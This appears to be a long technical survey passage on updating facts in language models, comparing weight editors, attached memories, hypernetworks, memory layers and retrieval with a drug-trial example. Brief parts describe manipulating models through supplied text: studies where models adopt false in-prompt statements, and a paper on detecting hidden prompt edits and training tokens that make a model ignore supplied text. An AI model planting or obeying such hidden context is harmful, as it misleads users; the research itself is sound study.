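A model can pass CounterFact's comparison of two answers without writing the new one. Another common scoring method uses teacher forcing, in which the scorer feeds the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer. Suppose the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", with each name counted as one token. The scorer checks whether the model predicts "Wilhelm", then supplies "Wilhelm" regardless and checks for "Conrad", and so on. A model that misses only the first name scores two thirds, although it might have named a different physicist if it had written the answer itself. The scorer also stops at the end of the correct answer, so it misses anything the model would have added.

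Yang and colleagues tested six editing methods under more realistic conditions. They built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three existing question-answering datasets, and edited each model with the correct answers to questions it had got wrong. Every edit started from the original model, so collapse did not affect the scores. The edited model then generated its own answer, with no preset length, and another model graded it. Llama-2-7B-chat answered 38.5 percent of the questions correctly on average, compared with about 96 percent under the usual scoring. Scores on the older zsRE questions, averaged over three models, also fell, from 95.6 to 43.8 percent, so little of the drop came from using new questions.

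Teacher forcing affected scores less than cutting off the answer did. For MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, switching from teacher forcing to free generation lowered the score from 90.7 to 78.6 percent. In a separate comparison, letting the model decide when to stop lowered the score from 70.4 to 52.9 percent. Models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false, partly because the edits did not teach them to stop. *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier editing code left out the token that marks the end of an answer. Some of the drop may therefore reflect poor stopping rather than missing knowledge.

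The choice of scoring can change which method looks best. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, compared MEMIT on GPT-J with putting the new facts in the prompt. MEMIT scored higher (86.6 to 79.4 percent) when the test compared two answers' probabilities, but lower (46.2 to 51.1 percent) when the model had to generate the answer. Searching generated text for the right words can also count a match that doesn't answer the question. One model passed a question about where the politician Alcide De Gasperi worked because it mentioned that he was born in Rome.

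*The Mirage of Model Editing* tested six methods with realistic scoring and 1,000 successive edits, and they averaged about 9 percent. ROME and MEMIT scored 0.2 percent or less on every model. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did best, at 40.5 percent.

### Training on all the facts together

Editing studies had long treated fine-tuning as a weak baseline. *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* attributes its poor results to how those studies set it up. The usual code trained the model on one fact until the model had learned it, then moved to the next and never went back. Yang and colleagues taught 1,000 facts to Llama-3-8B this way and divided them into five groups. After all the training, the model got 96 percent of the last group right but only 51 percent of the first.

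Switching to several passes over the whole set, as in normal training, by itself raised success on the 1,000 facts from 75.3 to 99.7 percent for Llama-3-8B and from 41.1 to 100 percent for Mistral-7B. General ability still suffered until each training step was also computed from a mini-batch of facts instead of a single fact.

They then looked for the best weights to train by testing 160 locations in Llama-3-8B separately. Almost any location could store the facts, which fits Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing a fact does not show where to edit it. The locations differed more in how well the model handled rewording and how much general ability it lost. For Llama-3-8B, they chose one feed-forward matrix in layer 22.

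The resulting method, LocFT-BF, did well under free generation. After 3,000 zsRE edits, Llama-3-8B answered 99.0 percent of the edited questions correctly with LocFT-BF, compared with 64.5 percent with AlphaEdit and 26.2 percent with MEMIT. After 100,000 edits, Qwen2.5-72B answered 99.8 percent correctly, while its average score on five general tasks fell from 64.8 to 62.5 percent. On 930 medical edits, three smaller models each reached about 98 percent.

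That is strong evidence that a small part of a model can store many answers without collapse, but weaker evidence that the model can use them. Qwen2.5-72B answered only 57.6 percent of reworded questions correctly after its 100,000 edits, and the medical test had no reworded questions. None of the tests required reasoning from the new facts. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, Qwen3-32B mostly failed at this after ordinary fine-tuning. LocFT-BF trains on one question-answer pair per fact, so more varied training text would probably help. Yang and colleagues measured general ability instead of locality, so their results don't show what happens to closely related facts.

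LocFT-BF avoids the problem of sequential editing more than it solves it, because the developer adds each new finding to all the earlier ones and trains again. Training took 0.27 seconds per fact on Llama-3-8B. At that rate, a run over 100,000 facts would take about seven and a half hours. Collecting findings into batches would reduce the number of runs. The developer must also remove outdated findings from the set. If it still contained an old pair recommending drug B for disease D, each run would train the model on that answer alongside the new one.

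### What later fine-tuning removes

Developers often fine-tune a model for a new task after updating it. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, measured how many edits survive. Across three models edited with zsRE facts, later training on commonsense questions reduced edit success by an average of 38 percent when it changed all the weights, and by 29 to 30 percent with LoRA or a variant called DoRA. The averages conceal large differences between models, as the scores after 1,000 edits show:

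| Model | Editor | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

Full training looks worse overall because of its results on Llama-2-7B. On GPT-J, LoRA removed far more than full training did, so a developer can't assume LoRA is safer.

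AlphaEdit's edits were generally more fragile than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can freely overwrite the null space where AlphaEdit stores its edits, because the model's other outputs do not depend on it. This explanation is incomplete, because gradient descent changes a full weight matrix only along directions that the training inputs use, so it should leave unused directions alone. Changes in earlier layers may instead alter the keys, so that a question no longer retrieves the edited value.

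That could also help reconcile two results about freezing layers. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that GPT-2 XL lost edited facts more readily than facts from its original training, but retained both equally well when they fine-tuned only the layers after the 40th, well above the edit. When Cheng and colleagues froze only the edited layers of Llama-2-7B, freezing made retention worse. Success on 1,000 AlphaEdit edits fell from 100 to 60.3 percent, compared with 90.6 percent when they trained every layer. The difference may be that Wen and Zhang also froze every layer below the edit, which kept the edited layer's keys the same.

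Until editing methods produce more durable changes, it is safer to fine-tune first and edit afterwards, or at least to retest every edit after fine-tuning. When fine-tuning erases an edit, the model does not always return to its old answer. One edit changed the city where an artist worked from Paris to Philadelphia, but after fine-tuning the model answered London. A model that lost the edit about disease D might likewise recommend a drug that neither trial had tested.

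## Memories and learned editors attached to a model

Weight edits can damage one another because they all change the same matrices. An attached memory avoids this by changing the answer only when a question matches a stored update, so how well it works depends heavily on what counts as a match.

### One lookup in GRACE

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, wrapped one layer of a model in a codebook. Each entry has three parts:

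- The key is the vector that enters the layer when the model reads the question to be corrected. In models that generate text, GRACE uses the question's last token.
- The value is a vector that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the layer's output at that token. Gradient descent finds it in 100 steps.
- The radius is the distance within which a question matches the key.

For an incoming vector h, GRACE finds the nearest key kᵢ and computes

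output = vᵢ if ‖h − kᵢ‖ < εᵢ, and layer(h) otherwise

where vᵢ is that key's value and εᵢ its radius.

Suppose a developer stores "Yes" as the answer to "Is drug A better than drug B for disease D?" In a layer with two dimensions, the key is (2, 1). Suppose also that drug B is the better treatment for disease E, and the model answers correctly when asked about it.

| Question | Incoming vector | Distance | Answer at radius 1 | Answer at radius 3 | Correct answer |
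|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is drug A better than drug B for disease D? | (2, 1) | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is drug B worse than drug A for disease D? | (3.5, 3) | 2.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is drug A better than drug B for disease E? | (2, 2.5) | 1.5 | No | Yes | No |
| Is drug B better than drug A for disease D? | (0.8, 2.6) | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |

At radius 1, the original question gets the new answer, but "Is drug B worse than drug A?" falls outside the radius and gets the old one. Widening the radius to 3 corrects that answer but makes the answer to the question about disease E wrong. No radius fixes the last question. At radius 1 the model answers it wrongly from its old weights, and at radius 3 it answers wrongly from the stored value, which can only produce "Yes".

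GRACE also adjusts the radii as edits arrive. If a new edit lands near a key with the same answer, GRACE enlarges that key's radius to cover the new edit. If the answers differ, it sets both radii to half the distance between the keys. Storing "No" for the disease E question would shrink both radii to 0.75.

GRACE worked well on a small T5 model with 60 million parameters. It stored 1,000 edits in 137 keys, and the model's score on its original questions fell from 0.72 to 0.69. Larger starting radii helped with new wordings but interfered more with other questions.

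On larger models that generate text, GRACE mostly works only when a question is worded exactly as it was in the edit. In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used GRACE to make 1,000 edits to Llama-2-7B. The model then answered 93 percent of the edited questions correctly, but only 8 percent of the reworded ones. They tried starting radii from 1 to 500, and none solved the problem. Repeated splitting shrinks the radii, and the vector at the last token seems to capture a question's meaning poorly.

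### A classifier and a second model

SERAC stores edits as text and passes a question to its second model only if a classifier matches the question to a stored edit. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) train the classifier to estimate the probability that a question falls within each edit's scope. SERAC uses the best match if its probability is at least 0.5. The second model can in principle handle both reversed questions about drugs A and B, because it reads the finding instead of repeating a fixed answer.

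Mitchell and colleagues tested ten edits at a time on T5-large, which has 770 million parameters. On a hard set that included true/false questions and implied facts, SERAC answered 91.3 percent correctly, and the best of the other methods reached 51.5 percent. Most of SERAC's errors came from the classifier that matches questions to edits, which recognized 85.5 percent of the hard questions that an edit should affect. When given the right edit, the second model answered 98.7 percent of those questions correctly.

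A fast classifier that compares fixed-length summaries may not distinguish a sentence reporting 105,000 deaths from one reporting 111,000. This is a problem for trial reports, which often differ mainly in their numbers. A classifier that processes the edit and the question together did better on a fact-checking test, but it raised the time per question from 7 to 19 milliseconds.

SERAC also passes the question to a model that may be much weaker than the original. Showing the retrieved edit to the original model instead, as retrieval systems do, scored only 27.8 percent on the hard set. But that model, T5-large, had learned to answer questions without supporting text, so the result is weak evidence about current chat models.

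### Side memories inside a layer

WISE keeps the update in the model's own format. It copies one feed-forward matrix W and trains only the copy, W′. For each incoming vector x, a router computes

score(x) = ‖(W′ − W)x‖

and uses the copy if the score exceeds a threshold, set at the lowest score among the stored edits. In the two-dimensional ROME example, the edited matrix was [[1, 0], [0.2, 1.8]] and the original was the identity. The new key (1, 1) scores 1, while the old keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 0.2 and 0.8. With a threshold of 0.9, the new key gets its edited output and both old keys keep exactly the outputs they had. Training widens this gap by penalizing high scores on unrelated text and low scores on edits.

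To keep edits from overwriting one another, WISE divides them into groups, trains each group on a random 20 percent of the copy's weights, and merges the results. It can also keep several copies and use the router to choose among them, but after 3,000 edits the router chose the right copy only about 60 percent of the time. Replaying earlier edits during training raised this to nearly 88 percent.

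Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025), in *MEMOIR*, instead add a matrix of zeros beside the original and let each edit change only some of its columns. In Llama-3-8B, the method works as follows:

1. Run the question through the model, average the layer's incoming vectors over all tokens, and subtract the average for unrelated questions.
2. Find the 4,096 largest of the 14,336 entries.
3. Apply a fixed shuffle to their positions, so that edits don't all fall on the columns that most questions use heavily.
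4. Train only the columns at the shuffled positions, and store the list of positions as a mask.
5. For a later question, compute a mask in the same way and find the stored mask that overlaps with it most. If they share at least 40 percent of their positions, use the added matrix with the stored mask. Otherwise, leave the added matrix off.

Similar questions produce similar masks, which lets the method recognize reworded questions. Two random masks of this size would share about 29 percent of their positions, so the threshold leaves only a moderate margin. Without the matching step, accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 100 to 68 percent.

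Wang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3-8B with zsRE questions, making one edit at a time:

| Method | Edits | Edited questions | Reworded questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 1,000 | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| WISE | 1,000 | 66% | 64% | 100% |
| AlphaEdit | 1,000 | 84% | 77% | 56% |
| MEMOIR | 1,000 | 94% | 85% | 100% |
| GRACE | 15,000 | 99% | 28% | 100% |
| WISE | 15,000 | 43% | 41% | 100% |
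| AlphaEdit | 15,000 | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| MEMOIR | 15,000 | 87% | 78% | 98% |

The attached memories avoid the collapse seen with AlphaEdit. The near-perfect scores on unrelated questions are less impressive than they look, because those questions are on entirely different topics, such as who wins football's golden boot in a tie.

The scores for edited questions may be inflated too. Published examples of WISE's mistakes include "Wime Kaurismäki" for "Aki Kaurismäki" and "Leez Shipbuilding" for "Lockheed Shipbuilding". Both start wrong and end correctly, a pattern that teacher forcing would produce.

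These memories also do little for reasoning. After 100 edits from another benchmark, RippleEdits, MEMOIR gave the new answer to 98 percent of the edited questions but correctly answered only 20 percent of the questions whose answers follow logically from the edits, compared with 22 percent for AlphaEdit.

### Training a network to make edits

MEND does change the original weights, but a separate network learns how to change them. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, start from the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use. For one token and one weight matrix, this gradient is δuᵀ, where u is the vector entering the matrix and δ is the slope of the loss with respect to the vector leaving it. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, but u and δ together contain only 8,192 numbers. A small network can therefore take them as input and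 return improved versions, ũ and δ̃. The edit is

new W = W − αδ̃ũᵀ

where α is a learned step size.

The small network practices on a large set of example edits. After each one, training adjusts it to reduce

loss = −0.1 log p(new answer | reworded question) + KL divergence on unrelated text

The KL divergence measures how far the edited model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. Fine-tuning on a single question provides no information about other wordings of that question. MEND is trained on practice edits to find changes that carry over to those wordings.

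MEND succeeded on 88 percent of edits to GPT-J, compared with 80 percent for fine-tuning, which raised the model's perplexity on other text more. In tests by Meng and colleagues, MEND made 10,000 updates to GPT-J in 98 seconds, while ROME took more than 12 hours.

However, MEND handles large numbers of edits badly. On BART-base, a model with 139 million parameters, success fell from 98 percent for one edit to 67 percent for 125 edits made together. Making edits one after another worked even less well. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B, success on the edited questions was 95 percent after one edit, 26 percent after ten and zero after 100. This is probably because the small network learned to edit the original model, and each edit moves the weights further from it.

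### From a document to an adapter in one pass

MEND is a hypernetwork, a network whose output changes the weights of another. Recent hypernetworks take a whole document as input and produce a LoRA adapter for it. An early example, *Generative Adapter* (2024), reads a text in chunks and generates a new adapter after each chunk.

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a hypernetwork with 309 million parameters for Gemma-2-2B. To add the report of the 2026 drug trial, it would take these steps:

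1. The unchanged model reads the report, and the hypernetwork collects the vectors for every token at every layer.
2. For each layer, eight learned query vectors use attention to gather information from these vectors, however long the report is.
3. Output layers turn the eight results into a LoRA adapter of rank 8 for one feed-forward matrix.
4. The model answers questions with the adapters attached and no report in its prompt.

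The hypernetwork H learns through distillation. For a document c, a question x and an answer y, training minimizes

KL( p(y | x, c) ‖ p with adapter H(c) (y | x) )

The teacher is the original model with the document in its prompt, and the student has the adapter instead of the document. Distillation usually requires writing questions about each document and training on them. This method trains once, over many documents, and can then process a new document in less than a second.

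On SQuAD passages, the model reached 82.5 percent of the score it had with the passage in its prompt. In a simpler test, it recalled a four-digit number hidden in up to 40,000 tokens of filler text almost perfectly, although the hypernetwork had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens. Neither test required the model to give up an earlier answer, as the result for drug A would.

*Doc-to-LoRA* generates each layer's adapter separately. Two later designs change how information reaches the adapter. *SHINE* (2026) appends learned memory tokens to the document and builds the adapter from their vectors at every layer. It trains first on general language modeling, including reconstructing text, and then on questions. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) generates the weights for all layers jointly.

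Adapters that each hold one document appear to cause little forgetting, though this depends on their type and size. *Where Should a Document Live* (2026) found that LoRA adapters of every rank tested preserved the model's general abilities. Adapters made of a small feed-forward network preserved them only up to a moderate size. At the largest size, the model's score on GSM8K mathematics problems fell from about 92 to about 60. LoRA also preserved abilities better with the same number of parameters, so its low rank seems to provide some of the protection.

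When papers keep arriving, the system must choose which adapter to attach for each question. *Latent Merger* (2026) trains a small module to combine the hypernetwork's internal vectors for several documents, then generates a single adapter from the result. Every question can then use the same adapter, but its rank stays fixed no matter how many documents it must represent.

The method has been applied to scientific text, but its accuracy there has not yet been tested. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) turns documents into adapters and queries the model about them. It assumes the answers are faithful and studies how the ideas relate to one another.

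### Updating a few slots at a time

A memory layer contains a very large table of keys and values. In *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019), the layer compares a query vector with the keys and returns a weighted sum of the few values whose keys match best. Each key combines two shorter sub-keys, so two lists of 1,000 sub-keys can define a million slots without requiring a million comparisons. In *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024), Berges, Oğuz and colleagues extended such layers to 128 billion parameters and found the largest gains on factual tasks.

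Training on new text can then change only a few slots. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) chooses them with TF-IDF, a score borrowed from text search. In its simplest form,

score = uses in the new text × log(all background batches / background batches that use the slot)

A memory slot that the model uses 20 times while processing a report on disease D scores 138 if the model uses it in only 1 of 1,000 background batches, and 2 if it uses it in 900. A high-scoring slot is rarely used for other text, so updating it should disturb less old knowledge. On factual questions, updating high-scoring slots gave a better balance of learning and forgetting than either full training or LoRA.

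Most existing models have no memory layers, but a developer can add them. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026) put them into three layers of a Qwen model with 494 million parameters. It trained the new layers first on 50,000 assistant responses, then on 60,000 medical exam questions. Each step of the second stage changed at most 1.38 million memory parameters, compared with about 9 million for LoRA.

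*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) also added memory layers to pretrained models. The layers learned new answers quickly with minimal forgetting, while full training learned little and severely reduced GSM8K scores. The paper's second method for choosing slots, based on KL divergence, retained more when the new text gave only a weak signal.

### Storage, cost and retraction

| Method | Storage | Training before the first update | Cost per question |
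|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | Two vectors and a radius per entry | None | 1.32 times the unedited model's time, on a small T5 |
| SERAC | About 3 KB per edit, plus two extra models | The classifier and the second model | 92 ms instead of 87 for unaffected questions on T5-large |
| WISE | One copied matrix, 0.64% of Llama-2-7B | None | About 3% more time |
| MEMOIR | One added matrix, plus a mask per edit | None | A comparison with the stored masks |
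| MEND | Nothing beyond the changed weights | Less than a day on one GPU | None |
| Document to adapter | One adapter per document, or its text | The hypernetwork | None for rereading the document |
| Sparse memory layers | One large table | The memory layers | A lookup of a few slots |

For comparison, placing the documents in the prompt added about 1,000 to 11,000 tokens to every question in the tests in *Where Should a Document Live*. But a rank-8 adapter for Gemma-2-2B contains about 2.4 million numbers, so storing one for each of MedKIT's 6,196 comparisons would take about 15 billion numbers, several times the size of the model. *vSFT* (2026) notes that a developer can store and edit the text instead, and generate the adapter only when a question needs it.

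If a journal retracts the 2026 trial, the finding is simplest to remove with SERAC. The developer deletes one line of text, and the original model answers the question again. Deleting a GRACE entry works the same way, unless the entry covers several findings. That could easily happen with yes/no questions, because GRACE merges nearby edits that share an answer.

The other methods mix updates together to some degree. After merging, WISE has no separate piece to remove, so the developer would have to train the copy again without the retracted finding. With MEMOIR, deleting the mask should stop the question from matching, but the edit's changes remain in columns that other edits also use. A developer can subtract a saved MEND change exactly if all the edits came from one batch, but if they were made in sequence, later edits were computed from weights that already included that change.

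If a trial is retracted, a developer can easily discard its adapter if it was kept separate, but has to generate a merged adapter again from the remaining documents. Restoring old values in a sparse memory layer would also erase any later findings that changed the same slots. Every method requires a record of which update came from which paper, including updates from later reviews that counted the retracted trial in their results.

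## Supplying the finding in the prompt

A developer can update a model by putting the text of a finding in the prompt. The model can then cite the source, and the developer can remove a retracted trial by deleting its document. But the model can use a finding only if someone pastes it in or a search retrieves it, so a bad search can lead to a wrong answer.

### From a collection of papers to an answer

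For the drug A question, a retrieval system would work as follows:

1. Collect papers, along with their dates and any retraction notices.
2. Split each paper into passages short enough for several to fit in a prompt.
3. Index the passages, so that a search doesn't have to read them all.
4. Turn "What is the best treatment for disease D?" into a search.
5. Rank the passages and keep the best few.
6. Insert them before the question, with an instruction on how to use them.
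7. Have the model answer and cite the passages it relied on.

Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and rare words count for more. It misses a report that uses another name for disease D. Vector search can find that report. An embedding model turns the question and each passage into vectors, q and p, and the system compares their directions:

similarity = q · p / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

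Vector search handles dates poorly. *RAG or Learning* notes that embeddings often fail to separate events that happened at different times. An older and a newer trial of the same drugs for the same disease would have similar embeddings.

An agent can search repeatedly. After each search, the model either answers or searches again with new keywords. It might find the 2019 trial first, then look for later comparisons of the two drugs.

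In-context knowledge editing (IKE) adds worked examples to the new fact. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) writes the full prompt as

p_IKE(s, r, o*) ⊕ p(s, r)

where p(s, r) is the question, p_IKE is the editing prompt and ⊕ joins the two texts. For drug A, the editing prompt could state the 2026 result and then show examples about other diseases. In one, a reworded question gets the new answer. In another, a question on a different subject keeps its old answer. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which a retriever helps assemble the prompt. A simpler variant, which *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses, puts only the new facts before the question.

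The examples take up space in every prompt, and *Persuasion Tokens* tries to replace them with a much shorter text. Users may also not know that someone has edited their prompt. *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) detected IKE edits using only the ten highest next-token probabilities and trained special tokens that make a model ignore the supplied text.

### Where the drug A answer goes wrong

| What the search returns | What the model may do | What could help |
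|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Answer "drug B" from its weights | A fuller collection or better search terms |
| Only the 2019 trial | Answer "drug B" and cite a real paper | Ranking by date, or updating the collection |
| Both trials | Choose either result | Showing each trial's date and size |
| The 2026 trial | Keep its trained belief in drug B | A clearer instruction or a fuller report |

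An answer based only on the 2019 trial is especially hard to catch, because a reader who checks the citation will find that the paper supports it.

### When the prompt contradicts the weights

Recent models usually accept a single statement that contradicts what they learned. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 questions, such as who directed a film, and put a false one-sentence answer before each. In another condition, the model first answered on its own and then saw the false statement, introduced as a new source that disagreed. A separate run of 100 questions told the model to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model followed the false statement:

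| Model | Statement alone, well-known facts | After answering, obscure facts | After answering, well-known facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

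When told to use only the document, all five models followed it almost every time. DeepSeek's rates after answering were low partly because it hedged, giving neither answer about a quarter of the time.

A model that sees the 2026 report along with the question would therefore probably accept it, though it might be less likely to do so if it had already recommended drug B in the conversation. But these models accepted unsupported false statements, so they would probably accept a flawed report too. The questions were also mostly about films and books, and GPT-5.5 answered only 62 percent correctly without a document, so in many cases it may have had no firm belief to give up.

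The wording of the prompt also affects whether a model uses the information supplied. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models false statements about capitals, authors and other facts. Larger models tended to rely more on memory. Replacing the one-sentence statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to follow the prompt, by a median of 19 percentage points. In Qwen3-14B, rephrasing the question as a sentence beginning "Of course" shifted the share of memorized answers by 95 percentage points. A developer should therefore supply a full abstract instead of a one-line summary, and test several wordings.

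Facts that change may be harder to update through the prompt. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that prompts are least effective at shifting models' answers about facts that change over time or that people dispute, and that these traits predict a prompt's effect better than a fact's popularity does. Jeripity Venkata found the opposite, but used mostly stable facts, and treatment advice is closer to the changing kind.

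If a search returns both drug trials, the model may favor the 2019 trial because it matches the model's training. Jeripity Venkata reviews earlier studies that found models favored passages matching their training when passages conflicted.

*MIRAGE* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that need several facts in sequence. When a supplied fact contradicted the model's memory, the model typically erred by answering from memory. When the fact was entirely new, it tended to invent an answer. The model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be true separated the two cases well, with values near 1 for contradicting facts and near 0 for new ones. To repair answers that don't fit the question, the method keeps the model's own answer if this estimate is high and uses the retrieved text otherwise. With one edit, GPT-4o's accuracy on the paper's benchmark was 73.7 percent, compared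 with 52.2 percent for the best earlier method. Yet the rule looks risky for drug A, because a model confident about drug B would keep that answer.

### The case for leaving the weights alone

He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, argue that developers should stop editing weights for small updates. New facts arrive a few at a time, and a text collection can grow without each addition damaging the last. People can also read the stored text and trace an answer to it. Their alternative, selective contextual reasoning, has three steps:

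1. Vector search finds the stored facts most similar to the question.
2. The model picks the one that best answers the question, or reports that none does.
3. The model answers with that fact in its prompt, or from its weights if it found none.

The selection step exists because similarity alone can't distinguish a question about Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from one about his mother. Irrelevant text can also do harm. Jeripity Venkata cites an experiment in which six models abandoned their trained answers more than 60 percent of the time when given added context, even when it was irrelevant.

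He and colleagues compared the method with ten editors, applying the updates one at a time and letting the models write their own answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B after 839 false facts about popular subjects:

| Method | Edited questions | Reworded questions | Other facts retained | Consequences of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% | 7.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 58.5% | 42.4% | 16.9% | 13.8% |
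| GRACE | 95.4% | 0.1% | 98.4% | 8.0% |
| WISE | 1.9% | 2.4% | 88.7% | 6.4% |
| Selective contextual reasoning | 92.4% | 83.6% | 98.0% | 35.3% |

Only selective contextual reasoning did well on all of the first three measures. It still got about two thirds of the consequences wrong, and it depends on the model's reading ability. The older Llama-2-7B answered only 52.3 percent of the edited questions correctly with this method.

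The test also made retrieval easy, because each update was one short statement and no older paper in the collection contradicted it. The comparison left out training on many generated documents. It also left out fine-tuning with several passes over all the facts, which worked much better than editing in later tests. The results are therefore strong evidence against making long series of edits, but weaker evidence against training.

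### Ranking by date

In *RAG or Learning*, Liu, Cao and Li tested what happens when facts keep changing. They extracted 513 statements from Wikipedia, each with a subject, relation, object and date between January 2024 and October 2025. The ten topics included company leadership, disease outbreaks and scientific discoveries. They wrote 111 questions about events before 2024, 513 about a fact on one date, 218 about one subject on several dates, and 59 that combine facts about different subjects. They added 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, to check whether updating a model made its other answers worse.

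All three models they tested, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, have cutoffs before 2024. The researchers also introduced a retrieval method, Chronos, which works as follows:

1. The model extracts the subjects and the time period from the question.
2. For each subject, a search ranks the stored facts by similarity and date.
3. The model adds relevant earlier facts from its own weights.
4. It then adds a missing fact or runs one more search.
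5. The system arranges everything by date, makes a separate timeline for each subject, and gives both arrangements to the model.

The ranking formula in step 2 is

score = a · similarity + (1 − a) · exp(−time distance / τ)

Time distance is the number of days between a fact's date and the period in the question, and it is zero for facts inside that period. The researchers set a to 0.75 and τ to 180 days. Suppose the 2019 trial happens to match the wording of the drug question better:

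| Trial | Similarity | Score for a question about 2026 | Score for a question about 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.90 | 0.675 | 0.925 |
| 2026 | 0.80 | 0.850 | 0.600 |

Similarity alone would rank the 2019 trial first for both questions. Including dates puts the right trial first for each. But the formula doesn't account for study quality, so a small, badly run trial from 2026 would outrank an equally similar large one from 2024.

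The next table gives the share of correct answers:

| Model and method | Before 2024 | One date | Several dates | Several subjects | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no update | 46.0% | 11.3% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 45.5% |
| ROME | 10.8% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 44.9% |
| MEMIT | 25.2% | 8.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 42.6% |
| WISE | 46.9% | 11.1% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 46.5% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 35.1% | 71.2% | 4.1% | 10.2% | 40.3% |
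| Plain retrieval | 10.8% | 80.3% | 39.9% | 17.0% | 45.4% |
| Repeated search | 6.3% | 64.5% | 47.3% | 32.2% | 48.0% |
| Chronos | 50.5% | 92.4% | 63.8% | 61.0% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4o, no update | 61.3% | 14.8% | 3.2% | 5.1% | 67.3% |
| Plain retrieval | 9.9% | 86.7% | 50.5% | 25.4% | 64.9% |
| Repeated search | 7.2% | 93.4% | 56.4% | 45.8% | 69.9% |
| Chronos | 64.0% | 96.3% | 66.5% | 71.2% | 71.4% |

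Claude 3 Haiku showed much the same pattern, averaging 48.6 percent across the five question types with plain retrieval, 56.9 percent with repeated search and 73.1 percent with Chronos.

With LoRA, the model learned many of the individual facts but couldn't combine them. In one example, the model edited with WISE named Elon Musk as the world's richest person on all five dates, although the title had changed hands several times.

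The prompt probably caused plain retrieval's collapse on older questions, though the result looks like forgetting. The prompt limited the model to the retrieved facts, and the collection held nothing from before 2024. Chronos avoids the problem by asking the model for earlier facts. When the researchers removed that step, GPT-4o's score on older questions fell from 64.0 to 6.3 percent. A plain retrieval system that let the model fall back on its weights might have done much better.

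The date formula also accounts for only part of Chronos's advantage. Without it, GPT-4o lost 4.3 points on questions about one date and 11.9 on those about several subjects. Removing the separate timelines lowered its scores more, by 6.4 and 20.3 points. So for the drug question, a short history of the trials may help more than a better ranking. Chronos also worked from short, cleanly dated statements, which a collection of full papers would not provide.

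### Rewriting the collection when a paper arrives

Journals attach notices to retracted papers, but they don't mark a sound trial that later evidence has superseded. Someone has to track these changes, or the collection will fill with outdated advice. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*, have a model do this work. Their system, ERASE, stores separate facts, each with a record of the dates on which it was known to be true or false. When a document arrives, the system takes three steps:

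1. It retrieves the stored facts most similar to the document.
2. The model marks each one as supported, unaffected or false. Where it can, it rewrites a false fact into a true one.
3. The model extracts new facts from the document and adds them.

When the 2026 trial is published, "drug B is the best treatment for disease D" should become false, but "the 2019 trial found drug B better" should stay. Rewriting the old fact also erases its history, so in a collection of scientific findings it would be better to keep outdated advice and mark it as false.

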